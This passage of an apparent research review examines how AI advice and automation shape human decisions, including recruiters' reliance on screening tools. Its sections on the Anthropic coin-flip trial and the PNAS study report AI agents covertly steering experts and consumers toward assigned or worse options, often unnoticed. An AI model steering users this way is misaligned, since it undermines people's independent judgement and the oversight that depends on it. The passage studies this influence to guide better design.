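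Researchers can still measure how far advice moves someone. For numerical judgements, they use the weight on advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between the initial estimate and the advice. If a recruiter scores an applicant at 50, the tool suggests 70 and the recruiter settles on 60, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The weight does not show whether the recruiter was wise to change the score.

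Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording how people check the output, such as whether they open its sources or ask follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little checking is a warning sign even when nobody can grade the result. They also propose judging reliance by outcomes, so that a person counts as over-relying if they use the system and fail to achieve their goal. That seems reasonable for writing or coding, where the user soon finds out whether the result works. In hiring, a sensible choice of candidate can still turn out badly, so this test would count bad luck as bad judgement. It would also miss applicants who were wrongly rejected.

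Planted errors avoid much of this problem because the employer knows the right answers in those cases. Peh and colleagues' work on tests that let job candidates use AI gives a mathematical reason to value such cases. If candidates who cannot do the human part of a task submit the AI's answer, their success rate cannot fall below *c*, the rate at which copied answers succeed. This multiplies the information the task provides about a candidate by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *P* is the candidate's own chance of success with the AI's help. On a task where copying succeeds 80% of the time and the candidate succeeds 84% of the time, about 5% of the information remains. An employer that judges its recruiters on routine cases, which the tool mostly gets right, is therefore largely measuring the tool's performance.

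Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, test the recommendation rather than the person relying on it. They ask a language model to choose between two options, then check whether its choice holds under four kinds of change: repeating the question, rewording it or reordering the options, adding detail to the situation, and moving to a related situation. A choice that changes under repetition or rewording gets the lowest grade, "no warrant", and one that holds under all four changes gets "strong warrant". For all seven models tested, higher-graded recommendations tended to attract more agreement among independent human judges, and the relationship was statistically significant for six.

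Such a test could help a recruiter decide which recommendations to examine closely. If the tool recommends whichever of two applicants is listed first, its recommendation is very weak evidence that the applicant is better. But a tool that consistently marked applicants down for career gaps could pass all four tests, so failing them is stronger evidence against a recommendation than passing them is for it.

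### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have also asked whether people tend to reject or welcome advice from software. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had done during and after a business degree. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw the results of 15 forecasts from a statistical model, a third saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group skipped the practice.

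Participants then faced 10 more forecasts, each worth a dollar if it was close enough to the correct answer, and had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all 10. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform a person. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

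Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then let them revise the guess after seeing advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The average weight on advice, meaning the share of the distance people moved from their first guess to the advice, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the human estimate, a moderate difference (0.42 standard deviations). People also gave more weight to the algorithm when forecasting songs' chart positions (215 participants) and romantic attraction (286 participants). Other researchers who were given a description of the attraction experiment predicted that people would prefer the human advice.

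Appreciation in this sense does not imply overreliance. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so participants would have done best to move their estimates almost all the way to the advice. Even the group that thought the advice came from an algorithm moved less than halfway on average.

The two results are fairly easy to reconcile, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured what people do after watching an algorithm make mistakes, whereas participants in the weight experiment had no record of the algorithm's performance. Logg and colleagues point out that in the control groups of the 2015 studies, where people had seen no forecasts, participants chose the model more often than the human. They also found that appreciation weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. In their research, professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice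 less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Later summaries add further conditions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on a review by Jussupow and colleagues, which found that aversion to algorithms is strongest when the alternative is a human expert or someone close to the user, and that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves results. The review dates from 2020, before employers had today's AI agents, so its conclusions may not apply to them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from earlier work that attitudes vary widely with the person and the context, and that willingness to use an algorithm depends more on believing it is effective than on feeling comfortable with it. The type of task may also matter, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people are less willing to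 rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, although the attraction forecasts are an exception.

Recruiters are professionals and compare the tool's judgement with their own, both of which make aversion to the tool more likely. But while they find out at the interview if the tool has recommended someone unsuitable, they usually never learn that it has wrongly rejected someone. If people lose confidence mainly after seeing errors, recruiters could come to doubt the tool's recommendations while still accepting its rejections, which would leave applicants least protected from being wrongly rejected.

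### Whether these studies varied autonomy

None of the main experiments in this section varied the system's degree of autonomy. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) varied what people had seen of the model's performance, Logg and colleagues varied the apparent source of the advice, and Schemmer and colleagues varied the explanation. The 2015 studies cannot show how a given level of autonomy affects reliance, because participants chose the level themselves. They handed over all 10 forecasts or kept them all, which resembles a choice between full automation and none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey came closer to varying autonomy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) by letting some people adjust the model's forecasts, which made them more willing to use it.

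The review by Jussupow and colleagues is more directly relevant to autonomy because it found that people prefer systems that advise and have limited power to act. But we can't infer reliance from this preference, since someone who dislikes an autonomous system may check it more carefully or may just put up with it. Raees and Papangelis note that all the approaches to appropriate reliance they reviewed assume that the person makes the final decision. 20 of their 22 studies used novices, so there is little evidence even about professionals who only receive advice.

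The usual measures also become harder to interpret once the system can act. A recruiter who accepts a screening tool's recommendation to reject an applicant has at least clicked a button, but if the tool rejects applicants unless stopped, a rejection could mean that the recruiter read the file and agreed, ran out of time, or never opened it. To compare the settings fairly, an experimenter would need to record recruiters' own judgements on the same applications, randomly assign the recruiters to different settings, and calculate both ratios for each setting. The recruiters would have to make those judgements well before the tool acted, because asking for them at the time would force everyone to read the files and remove the inattention the experiment is meant to detect.

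## How recommendations shape decisions that people still make

A person can have full authority over a decision and still choose whatever the software suggested. This can happen with the recruiter's tool at the "rank" and "recommend" settings, where it seems to leave the decision with the recruiter because it can't reject anybody. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a similar assumption that when experts hand work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

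### Anchors, filters and defaults

An anchor is an early figure or suggestion that pulls later judgements towards it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, notes that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974 and that it also occurs without AI. Once somebody in a meeting proposes a solution, the others tend to argue over its details and seldom look for a different one. Similarly, a recruiter who would have scored an applicant at 70 may settle on 55 after seeing a tool's score of 40.

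A filter limits what the person considers. If the tool displays only the 20 highest-scoring of 100 applicants and five good candidates are among the other 80, even a careful recruiter will miss all five. Filtering can also happen within a single applicant's file, when a summary leaves out the one job that would have changed the recruiter's mind.

A default is the option that takes effect unless someone picks another. For example, a hiring tool might open each form with "reject" already ticked. Agreeing then takes less effort than disagreeing, but the recruiter must still submit the form, which a tool that rejects applicants unless stopped doesn't require. Some defaults are harder to notice. A setting on a page the recruiter never opens might count career gaps as lost experience.

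A remedy for one of these effects may not help with the others. Recruiters are less anchored by a tool's scores when they score applicants themselves first, but this doesn't help applicants the tool never shows them.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. It is narrower than anchoring, which can come from a colleague as easily as from software. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, cites work by Klingbeil and colleagues showing that people may follow a recommendation that contradicts both the available information and their own assessment. A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues found the bias in both experts and novices, though more strongly in novices. Some working conditions probably encourage it. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, describes repetitive decisions that are hard to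 verify, carry little individual risk and bring little feedback, so people save effort by not examining each one. A recruiter with 80 proposed rejections is in much the same position, although the decisions carry more risk for the applicants.

### A trial in which coin flips set the advice

The most direct test of whether advisers influence decisions is *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from Anthropic, which makes the agent involved. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (statistical methods for estimating what effect one thing has on another) spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

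Each analyst acted as the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The cooperative had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. Its board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. The analysts submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

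They faced five decisions along the way, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
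| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about these instructions and, according to KIberblick, none suspected them.

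Coin flips decided which option the agent preferred, so it argued for each option to roughly half of the analysts. A large difference between the two halves' choices must therefore come from the agent. If the agent had chosen freely, frequent agreement might only have meant that analyst and agent both recognised the better option.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if it had no effect. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four effects for testing, meaning that they had put their planned analysis on record:

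| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a given option on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Making a given final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's preference made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The 72 points and the 86% are two measures of the same behaviour. If analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent opposed it, the difference is 72 points. Assuming nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whatever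 the agent favoured.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller and not statistically significant. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial measured this effect less precisely, and the true figure could be zero or quite large. The agent may also have affected the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, which deserves more caution, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%, or about ten fewer analysts.

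Suppose the advisory service raises crop yields by 5% and operating costs by 4%. Yield per hectare rises by 5%, which meets the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%, which falls short. An analyst who accepts the measure the agent suggests, and then bases a recommendation on the result, uses independent judgement only at the last step, when little is left to decide.

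KIberblick reports that even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them. The rate when the agent agreed was about 7%, inferred from the reported difference of 53 percentage points. These figures probably rest on few decisions, because the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of decisions.

The agent seems to have influenced analysts by all three routes. It usually gave its preference first, often to an analyst who probably had no opinion yet, so that preference could act as an anchor. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, which filtered what it gave the analyst to consider. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so the agent's preference presumably became the default. The trial can't show how much each route contributed.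 That would require separate experiments on who gives a preference first, how many options the agent presents and what happens if the analyst doesn't respond.

### What the analysts reported afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

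The evidence doesn't quite show that the experts followed the agent without noticing, as some of the coverage, including KIberblick's headline, concludes. Someone who is asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about hectares, even if they remember who suggested it. They may also repeat a good argument because it persuaded them, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

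The finding is still a problem for an employer that uses written justifications as evidence of independent review. A manager reading these analysts' explanations would usually have found sensible reasons and no sign of the agent's influence. Asking the analysts how confident they were would not have revealed it either, because those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

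### How far the result reaches

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The trial therefore measured influence rather than overreliance. The reliance ratios from the previous section require a right answer, so they can't be calculated here. The agent might have had less influence if one option had been clearly worse.

The trial also did not compare the AI with a human adviser. The analysts might have deferred just as often to a confident colleague who offered to write all the code, in which case the result would reflect ordinary anchoring more than anything specific to AI.

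Unlike an ordinary assistant, the agent in the trial had instructions to argue for one side. But KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. At work, then, the agent would still favour one side, usually the same one for everyone. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. Agreement among ten analysts at ten organisations is much weaker evidence when the same agent steered all of them.

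The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People working in their own field might hold firmer views. According to IT之家, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 could reveal only large differences between groups. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data.

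The researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had begun, which weakens registration's protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. This gives little reason to doubt an effect of 72 points, but more reason to be cautious about the borderline result for the final recommendation.

The trial shows that an agent can largely determine choices that formally belong to a person. Its main limit for the question of autonomy is that all 50 analysts worked with the same kind of agent at one setting. The trial therefore can't show whether the influence would shrink if the agent only answered questions, or grow if it finished the analysis before showing it to anyone.

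### When deferring is reasonable

The analysts may have had good reason to follow the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. An analyst who knows that the agent rarely makes such errors saves time by accepting its work.

The comparison is weaker than the main result because coin flips assigned the agent's preferences, not whether an analyst used AI. The people who worked without AI may have differed from the others in skill or effort. AI use probably still explains some of the 49-point gap in serious flaws. But skill at coding is poor evidence about which goal a cooperative should pursue. The choice between land and money as the measure of productivity depends on what the members want, while a faulty regression is a mistake regardless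 of their goals.

A smaller study suggests that people can also delegate too much of the technical work. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring assessment used at a major US company, all with the same agentic tool. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often completed less so that they could break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect weaker skills among those who delegated most. Both findings can hold, because an agent can improve the average analysis while its users still lose accuracy by delegating parts they should have checked.

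### When one option is worse

AI advice can also move people towards a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in which 233 people rated options before and after consulting an AI adviser. They chose between products, such as fitness trackers, or between ways to handle personal problems, such as a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. One adviser was neutral, another was secretly set up to promote a worse option, and a third was set up the same way but also given established techniques of influence.

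The two advisers with hidden aims raised the odds that people preferred the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Yet 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called these two advisers helpful in the financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The decisions were consumer and personal choices without professional stakes, and the advisers, unlike a normal workplace tool, were trying to mislead. Still, the experiment shows that people sometimes follow AI even when the options are not about equally good. It also gives employers a reason not to judge a tool by whether its users find it helpful.

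Radiologists have behaved differently. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they frequently overrode its high-confidence predictions. The advice had too little influence, at least when those predictions were right.

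The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one possible explanation is that the radiologists were judging images in their own specialty, whereas the analysts were new to farming and had often not yet formed a view. This would fit the evidence on algorithm aversion, where professionals gave software's advice less weight than lay people did. A recruiter could likewise give a recommendation less weight when filling a familiar kind of post than an unfamiliar one.

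### Two answers, smaller questions or one recommendation

If a single suggestion anchors people's judgment, showing more than one might weaken that effect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this and a format that splits the question into parts. They recruited more than 420 people online and used questions on general knowledge, long texts and detecting deception. For the two formats, they selected the 191 questions on which the AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, and reported accuracy on 122 of them.

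In the first format, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in 122. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly.

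Seeing the answers did not make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong, so Xu and colleagues' interpretation of this pattern as overreliance seems too strong. The small gain is still disappointing, since the second suggestion could be right when the first was wrong. They also found that participants anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut without checking it. A recruiter who sees "interview" above "reject" may therefore respond much as if the tool had recommended an interview. An employer could reduce this effect by randomising the order.

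The second format was subtask delegation. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them, and gave people the ones where its confidence was below 0.8 to answer. It then combined the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, 25 on questions about long passages and 18 on very hard exam questions. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on the three sets of questions about deception. Most sets contributed 30 or fewer of the 191 questions, so the figures for individual sets are rough.

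The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about human judgement, because the model passed on only 0.5% of the subtasks in that set. The paper describes the display inconsistently. Participants saw the model's proposed answers according to its methods section, but worked without them according to its results section. It is therefore hard to conclude that the format removed the anchor.

The failure on deception is the most instructive result for oversight. People had to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model divided the task into questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and included none about suspicious behaviour. Here too, the model filtered what people considered. A recruiter could likewise answer ten well-chosen questions about an applicant's qualifications without ever considering whether the screening criteria were fair.

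De Vries and colleagues ran the only experiment in this section that varied the system's degree of autonomy. Eleven physicians and ten medical students assessed forearm fractures in children, using two systems in random order. The more automated system recommended a single diagnosis and treatment and gave explanations to support them. The less automated one let users test and compare their own hypotheses and gave feedback on them. Medical experts scripted all the output and included wrong recommendations in three of the 12 cases.

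The researchers suggest that novices over-relied on the less automated system, even though it made them propose the answer themselves, because their accuracy in the faulty cases seemed to suffer more from the reduced automation than the experts' did. Their explanation, that a person needs some knowledge to come up with good hypotheses and interpret feedback on them, is plausible. But the difference between the groups was far from significant (*p* = 0.211), and the data supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The study included few people and few faulty cases, so it gives a reason to test novices separately but very little evidence about what such a test would find.

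### Explanations as a remedy

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, although in principle it should let a person see when the recommendation rests on bad reasons. De Vries and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) as showing that explanations may lead people to accept an AI system's reasoning even when it is incorrect. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that clinicians can instead feel they are competing with a system that recommends one option and defends it, and that some stop using it.

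Matschak and colleagues (2026) looked for both the helpful and the harmful effect in one online experiment. Two hundred participants classified prices with advice from an AI system, and only some saw which features had influenced each recommendation. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct initial answer for the system's wrong one, and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the system's correct one.

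They found that the transparency created by explanations had two opposing effects on switches from right to wrong. It was directly associated with fewer of these switches, but it also increased people's trust in the system's competence and the responsibility they attributed to the system, both of which were associated with more of them. They found no comparable effects when the system was right.

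The experiment varied only whether people saw explanations, not their trust or sense of responsibility, so its account of how explanations do harm is less certain than if it had varied them directly. The account also fits poorly with the hotel-review experiment in the previous section, where highlighting the influential words mainly affected how people treated correct advice. Employers can most safely conclude that adding explanations doesn't guarantee better review, and that a tool's supplier should show how often users catch its mistakes with and without explanations.

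The kind of explanation probably also matters. In the Anthropic trial, the agent gave honest reasons for its preference, and those reasons later appeared in the analysts' own accounts. An analyst would have learned more from hearing why a competent person might disagree.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The other common remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think about the case. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported that such designs can reduce overreliance, but their work predates AI agents that conduct an hour-long analysis and argue for their choices along the way.

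The Anthropic trial gives a rough idea of how often people hold out against an agent, though nobody had to state a view first. Given the coin flips, the agent should have opposed the option an analyst would otherwise have chosen in about half of all decisions. The analysts decided against the agent in 14% of decisions, so they held out in roughly 28% of the cases where it opposed them. Among those who had already taken a side, 40% held out. The difference is modest and may not be due to stating a view, since people who speak up early probably have stronger opinions.

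People in the hotel-review experiment, who all had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, kept their initial answers much more often than the analysts did. Without highlighting, they kept them about 70% of the time when the AI disagreed, whether its advice was right or wrong. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because these people saw only the AI's answer, while the analysts also saw arguments for it. But the rates suggest that requiring people to answer first may have a drawback. If it makes them keep their first answer regardless of the advice, it protects good and bad judgements equally, and the employer gains only where the reviewer's judgement is better than the tool's.

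Judging applications before seeing the tool's output also takes time, since a recruiter who does this for all 100 applications has done the work the tool was supposed to save. An employer could reserve the procedure for close cases, but if the tool decides which cases are close, it is again filtering which applications the recruiter judges independently.

People working with AI agents also can't commit to a view on a choice they don't know exists. For example, an analyst who hasn't noticed that farms can be weighted in two ways has no prior judgement to record. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore suggest making decision points visible during the work. They also suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's assessment first. Turner thinks much of this could be done with a file of standing instructions that requires a coding agent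 to make such choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

These proposals are easy to try, but the trial did not compare agents that worked this way with agents that didn't. Asking for both sides would probably help most with filtering, because the analyst would see the missing option. It may help less with anchoring, given how Xu and colleagues' participants treated the second of two answers. Analysts would also have to rely on the agent to recognise which of its steps involved a choice.

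## What happens to awareness and skill as systems do more

When a system handles more of a task, the user has to follow less of it. This saves effort while the system works but can leave the user poorly prepared to take over when it fails. Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

### From less work to a worse recovery

When the screening tool starts sorting all 100 applications, the recruiter gets through them faster, makes fewer slips, and spends the time saved on interviews or another post. As weeks pass without an obvious mistake, the recruiter opens fewer files. This reduced checking of a system that has usually worked is called complacency.

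When the recruiter opens fewer files, they lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what is likely to come next. People look less at a process that a system handles for them, so they miss changes. According to Wickens, they also understand the process less, partly because people remember what they did themselves better than what they watched (the generation effect), and partly because many systems don't show what they are doing or why.

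Suppose the employer changes its application form and the tool starts reading everyone's years of experience as zero. The recruiter has to notice that good applicants are missing, work out why, and judge the files by hand, with little recent knowledge of who has applied. According to Wickens, people cope worst with a tool's first failure because they don't expect it.

In his 2021 talk, Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. People steered the arm to a target by hand, by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or by letting an autopilot follow the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, which sent the arm towards a table, and the hazard warning also failed. The autopilot was fastest and most accurate on the routine trials, but people using it did worst on the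 seventh. The orange line improved routine work and only slightly worsened performance when it was wrong. People following the line still had their hands on the controls, which may have made it easier to stop in time.

### Eighteen experiments on the trade-off

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues. They searched for research from 1990 onwards and kept the 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. These comparisons make the evidence more relevant to autonomy than most research on AI advice, which keeps the system's role fixed.

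Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and then ranked them by result. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau (τ), which is easiest to see when there are no ties:

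τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ (*C* + *D*)

Here *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated condition has the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower one. The measure runs from −1 to 1. If only the most automated of three systems stands out as better, two pairs agree and one is tied, and τ is 0.82 after the usual correction for ties. The researchers then averaged τ across experiments:

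| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average τ | *p*-value (one-tailed) | Results of single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | below 0.001 | 12 better, 3 no effect, 1 worse |
| Performance on return to manual work | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 | 5 worse, 4 no effect or better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 | 5 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |
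| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 | 6 lower, 4 no effect, 2 higher |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The other three results are much less certain because they depend on one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, and only the one for routine performance would stay below 0.05. The ranks also do not show how large the effects were, so a τ of −0.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

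"Return to manual work" covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves. This figure therefore does not measure how much harder more automation makes it to discover a problem while the tool is still running. A recruiter knows when the tool has crashed, but may not notice that it is misreading the new form.

It is also unclear whether lost awareness causes the poor recovery. The meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so the two outcomes partly overlap. Wickens acknowledges in the talk that the awareness effect was weak and that the correlation does not establish a cause.

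An experiment with air traffic controllers gives better evidence on this point. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, and after several blocks of perfect advice it directed one into the path of another. Half the controllers also had a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes. The first failure harmed this group's performance much less, and they answered more questions about the airspace correctly. Their routine performance was slightly better too, so the display reduced the harm from failure without losing the benefit of the aid. But the side view also contained the information needed to spot the bad recommendation, which may explain its benefit more than a general improvement in awareness does.

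### Between analysing information and choosing an action

Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after returning to manual work. They suggest that people who choose an action themselves have to engage with the information behind it, and so know more when the system fails.

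The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured the return to manual work, with correlations of −0.816 and −1, and members of the meta-analysis team had co-written both studies. The boundary is plausible, but it came from looking through the data afterwards and needs more tests designed for the purpose.

If it does hold, the critical change in the recruiter's tool comes early, when it moves from ranking applicants, which is analysing information, to labelling them "reject", which is selecting an action. Recovery could therefore get much worse between the "rank" and "recommend" settings, even though the recruiter approves every rejection at both. An employer that worries only about letting software send emails would miss this earlier change.

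The researchers also rejected the simple recommendation that a medium degree of automation is best. In their data, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, even at low levels. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

### When the higher degree is worth it

Whether an employer should accept the trade-off depends on how often the system fails and how serious those failures are. In an invented example, the recruiter and the tool together decide 90% of routine cases correctly at low autonomy and 96% at high autonomy. When the tool fails, they get 70% right at low autonomy and 40% at high. The table shows the errors in 1,000 applications if the tool fails on 5% of them.

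| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 950 routine cases | 95 | 38 |
| Errors in 50 cases where the tool fails | 15 | 30 |
| Total errors | 110 | 68 |
| Total cost if errors during failures cost ten times as much | 245 | 338 |

High autonomy produces far fewer errors, but those made when the tool fails might well be more serious, because one fault can affect a whole group of applicants in the same way. If the tool rejects everyone who used the new form, the employer may have to reopen the competition or defend itself against a complaint.

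The break-even point follows from two differences. High autonomy saves 6 errors per 100 routine cases and adds 30 per 100 failure cases. If *f* is the share of cases in which the tool fails, and *k* is how many times more an error costs during a failure, the two settings cost the same when 6(1 − *f*) = 30*kf*, or:

*f* = 6 ÷ (6 + 30*k*)

When costs are equal (*k* = 1), high autonomy is better if failures make up less than about 17% of cases. When errors are ten times as costly (*k* = 10), that limit drops to about 2%.

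Real decisions are harder because the employer rarely knows *f*, and the 40% may depend on *f*. If people become more complacent as failures get rarer, the recruiter could have a lower success rate with a tool that fails once a year than with one that fails every week. A more reliable tool would still help overall in most cases, but by less than the formula implies.

### The nuclear control room

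The predicted costs of automation did not appear when licensed nuclear crews did realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. They compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. During the scenario, a relief valve failed to close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Workload, which was expected to fall, did not, and the crews handled the failure no worse with more automation.

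Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the effect, replied in the same journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). They raised five objections. The first was that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not, and a working system that helps with faults might well improve how crews handle them. This is a fair point about what the theory predicts, but the difference between a valve failure and an automation failure is less clear in practice. The stuck valve also kept the procedure system from going on to its next step, so the crew still had to deal with something the automation couldn't.

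Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators to rate how important various plant readings were. They pointed out that an operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. This objection seems right, and it weakens the finding that awareness rose, but it doesn't show that awareness fell. The meta-analysis also relied on some indirect measures.

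The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues criticized Jamieson and Skraaning for giving these ratings too little weight. The ratings fit the theory, but professionals might also report this because the automation is new to them, and the crews' measured performance did not get worse.

With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on performance. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), which makes a large effect in that setting less likely.

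The last objection was that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It therefore could not test for a trade-off between routine and failure conditions, but it could still test whether more automation makes failures worse.

In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex work. Wickens and colleagues agreed that the question remains open in such settings. Their objections show that the experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but do not provide evidence that experienced professionals suffer from it. The effect is reasonably well supported in simple laboratory tasks, but evidence is lacking for complex work, where employers most need an answer.

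All of this work also predates AI agents built on language models. The automation in these experiments drew guidance lines, recommended manoeuvres or stepped through fixed procedures. An agent can write a fluent account of flawed work, which might make a failure harder to notice. It can also answer questions about its work, which might help a person catch up faster than a control-room display would. The older experiments cannot show which effect matters more.

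### Losing the skill to take over

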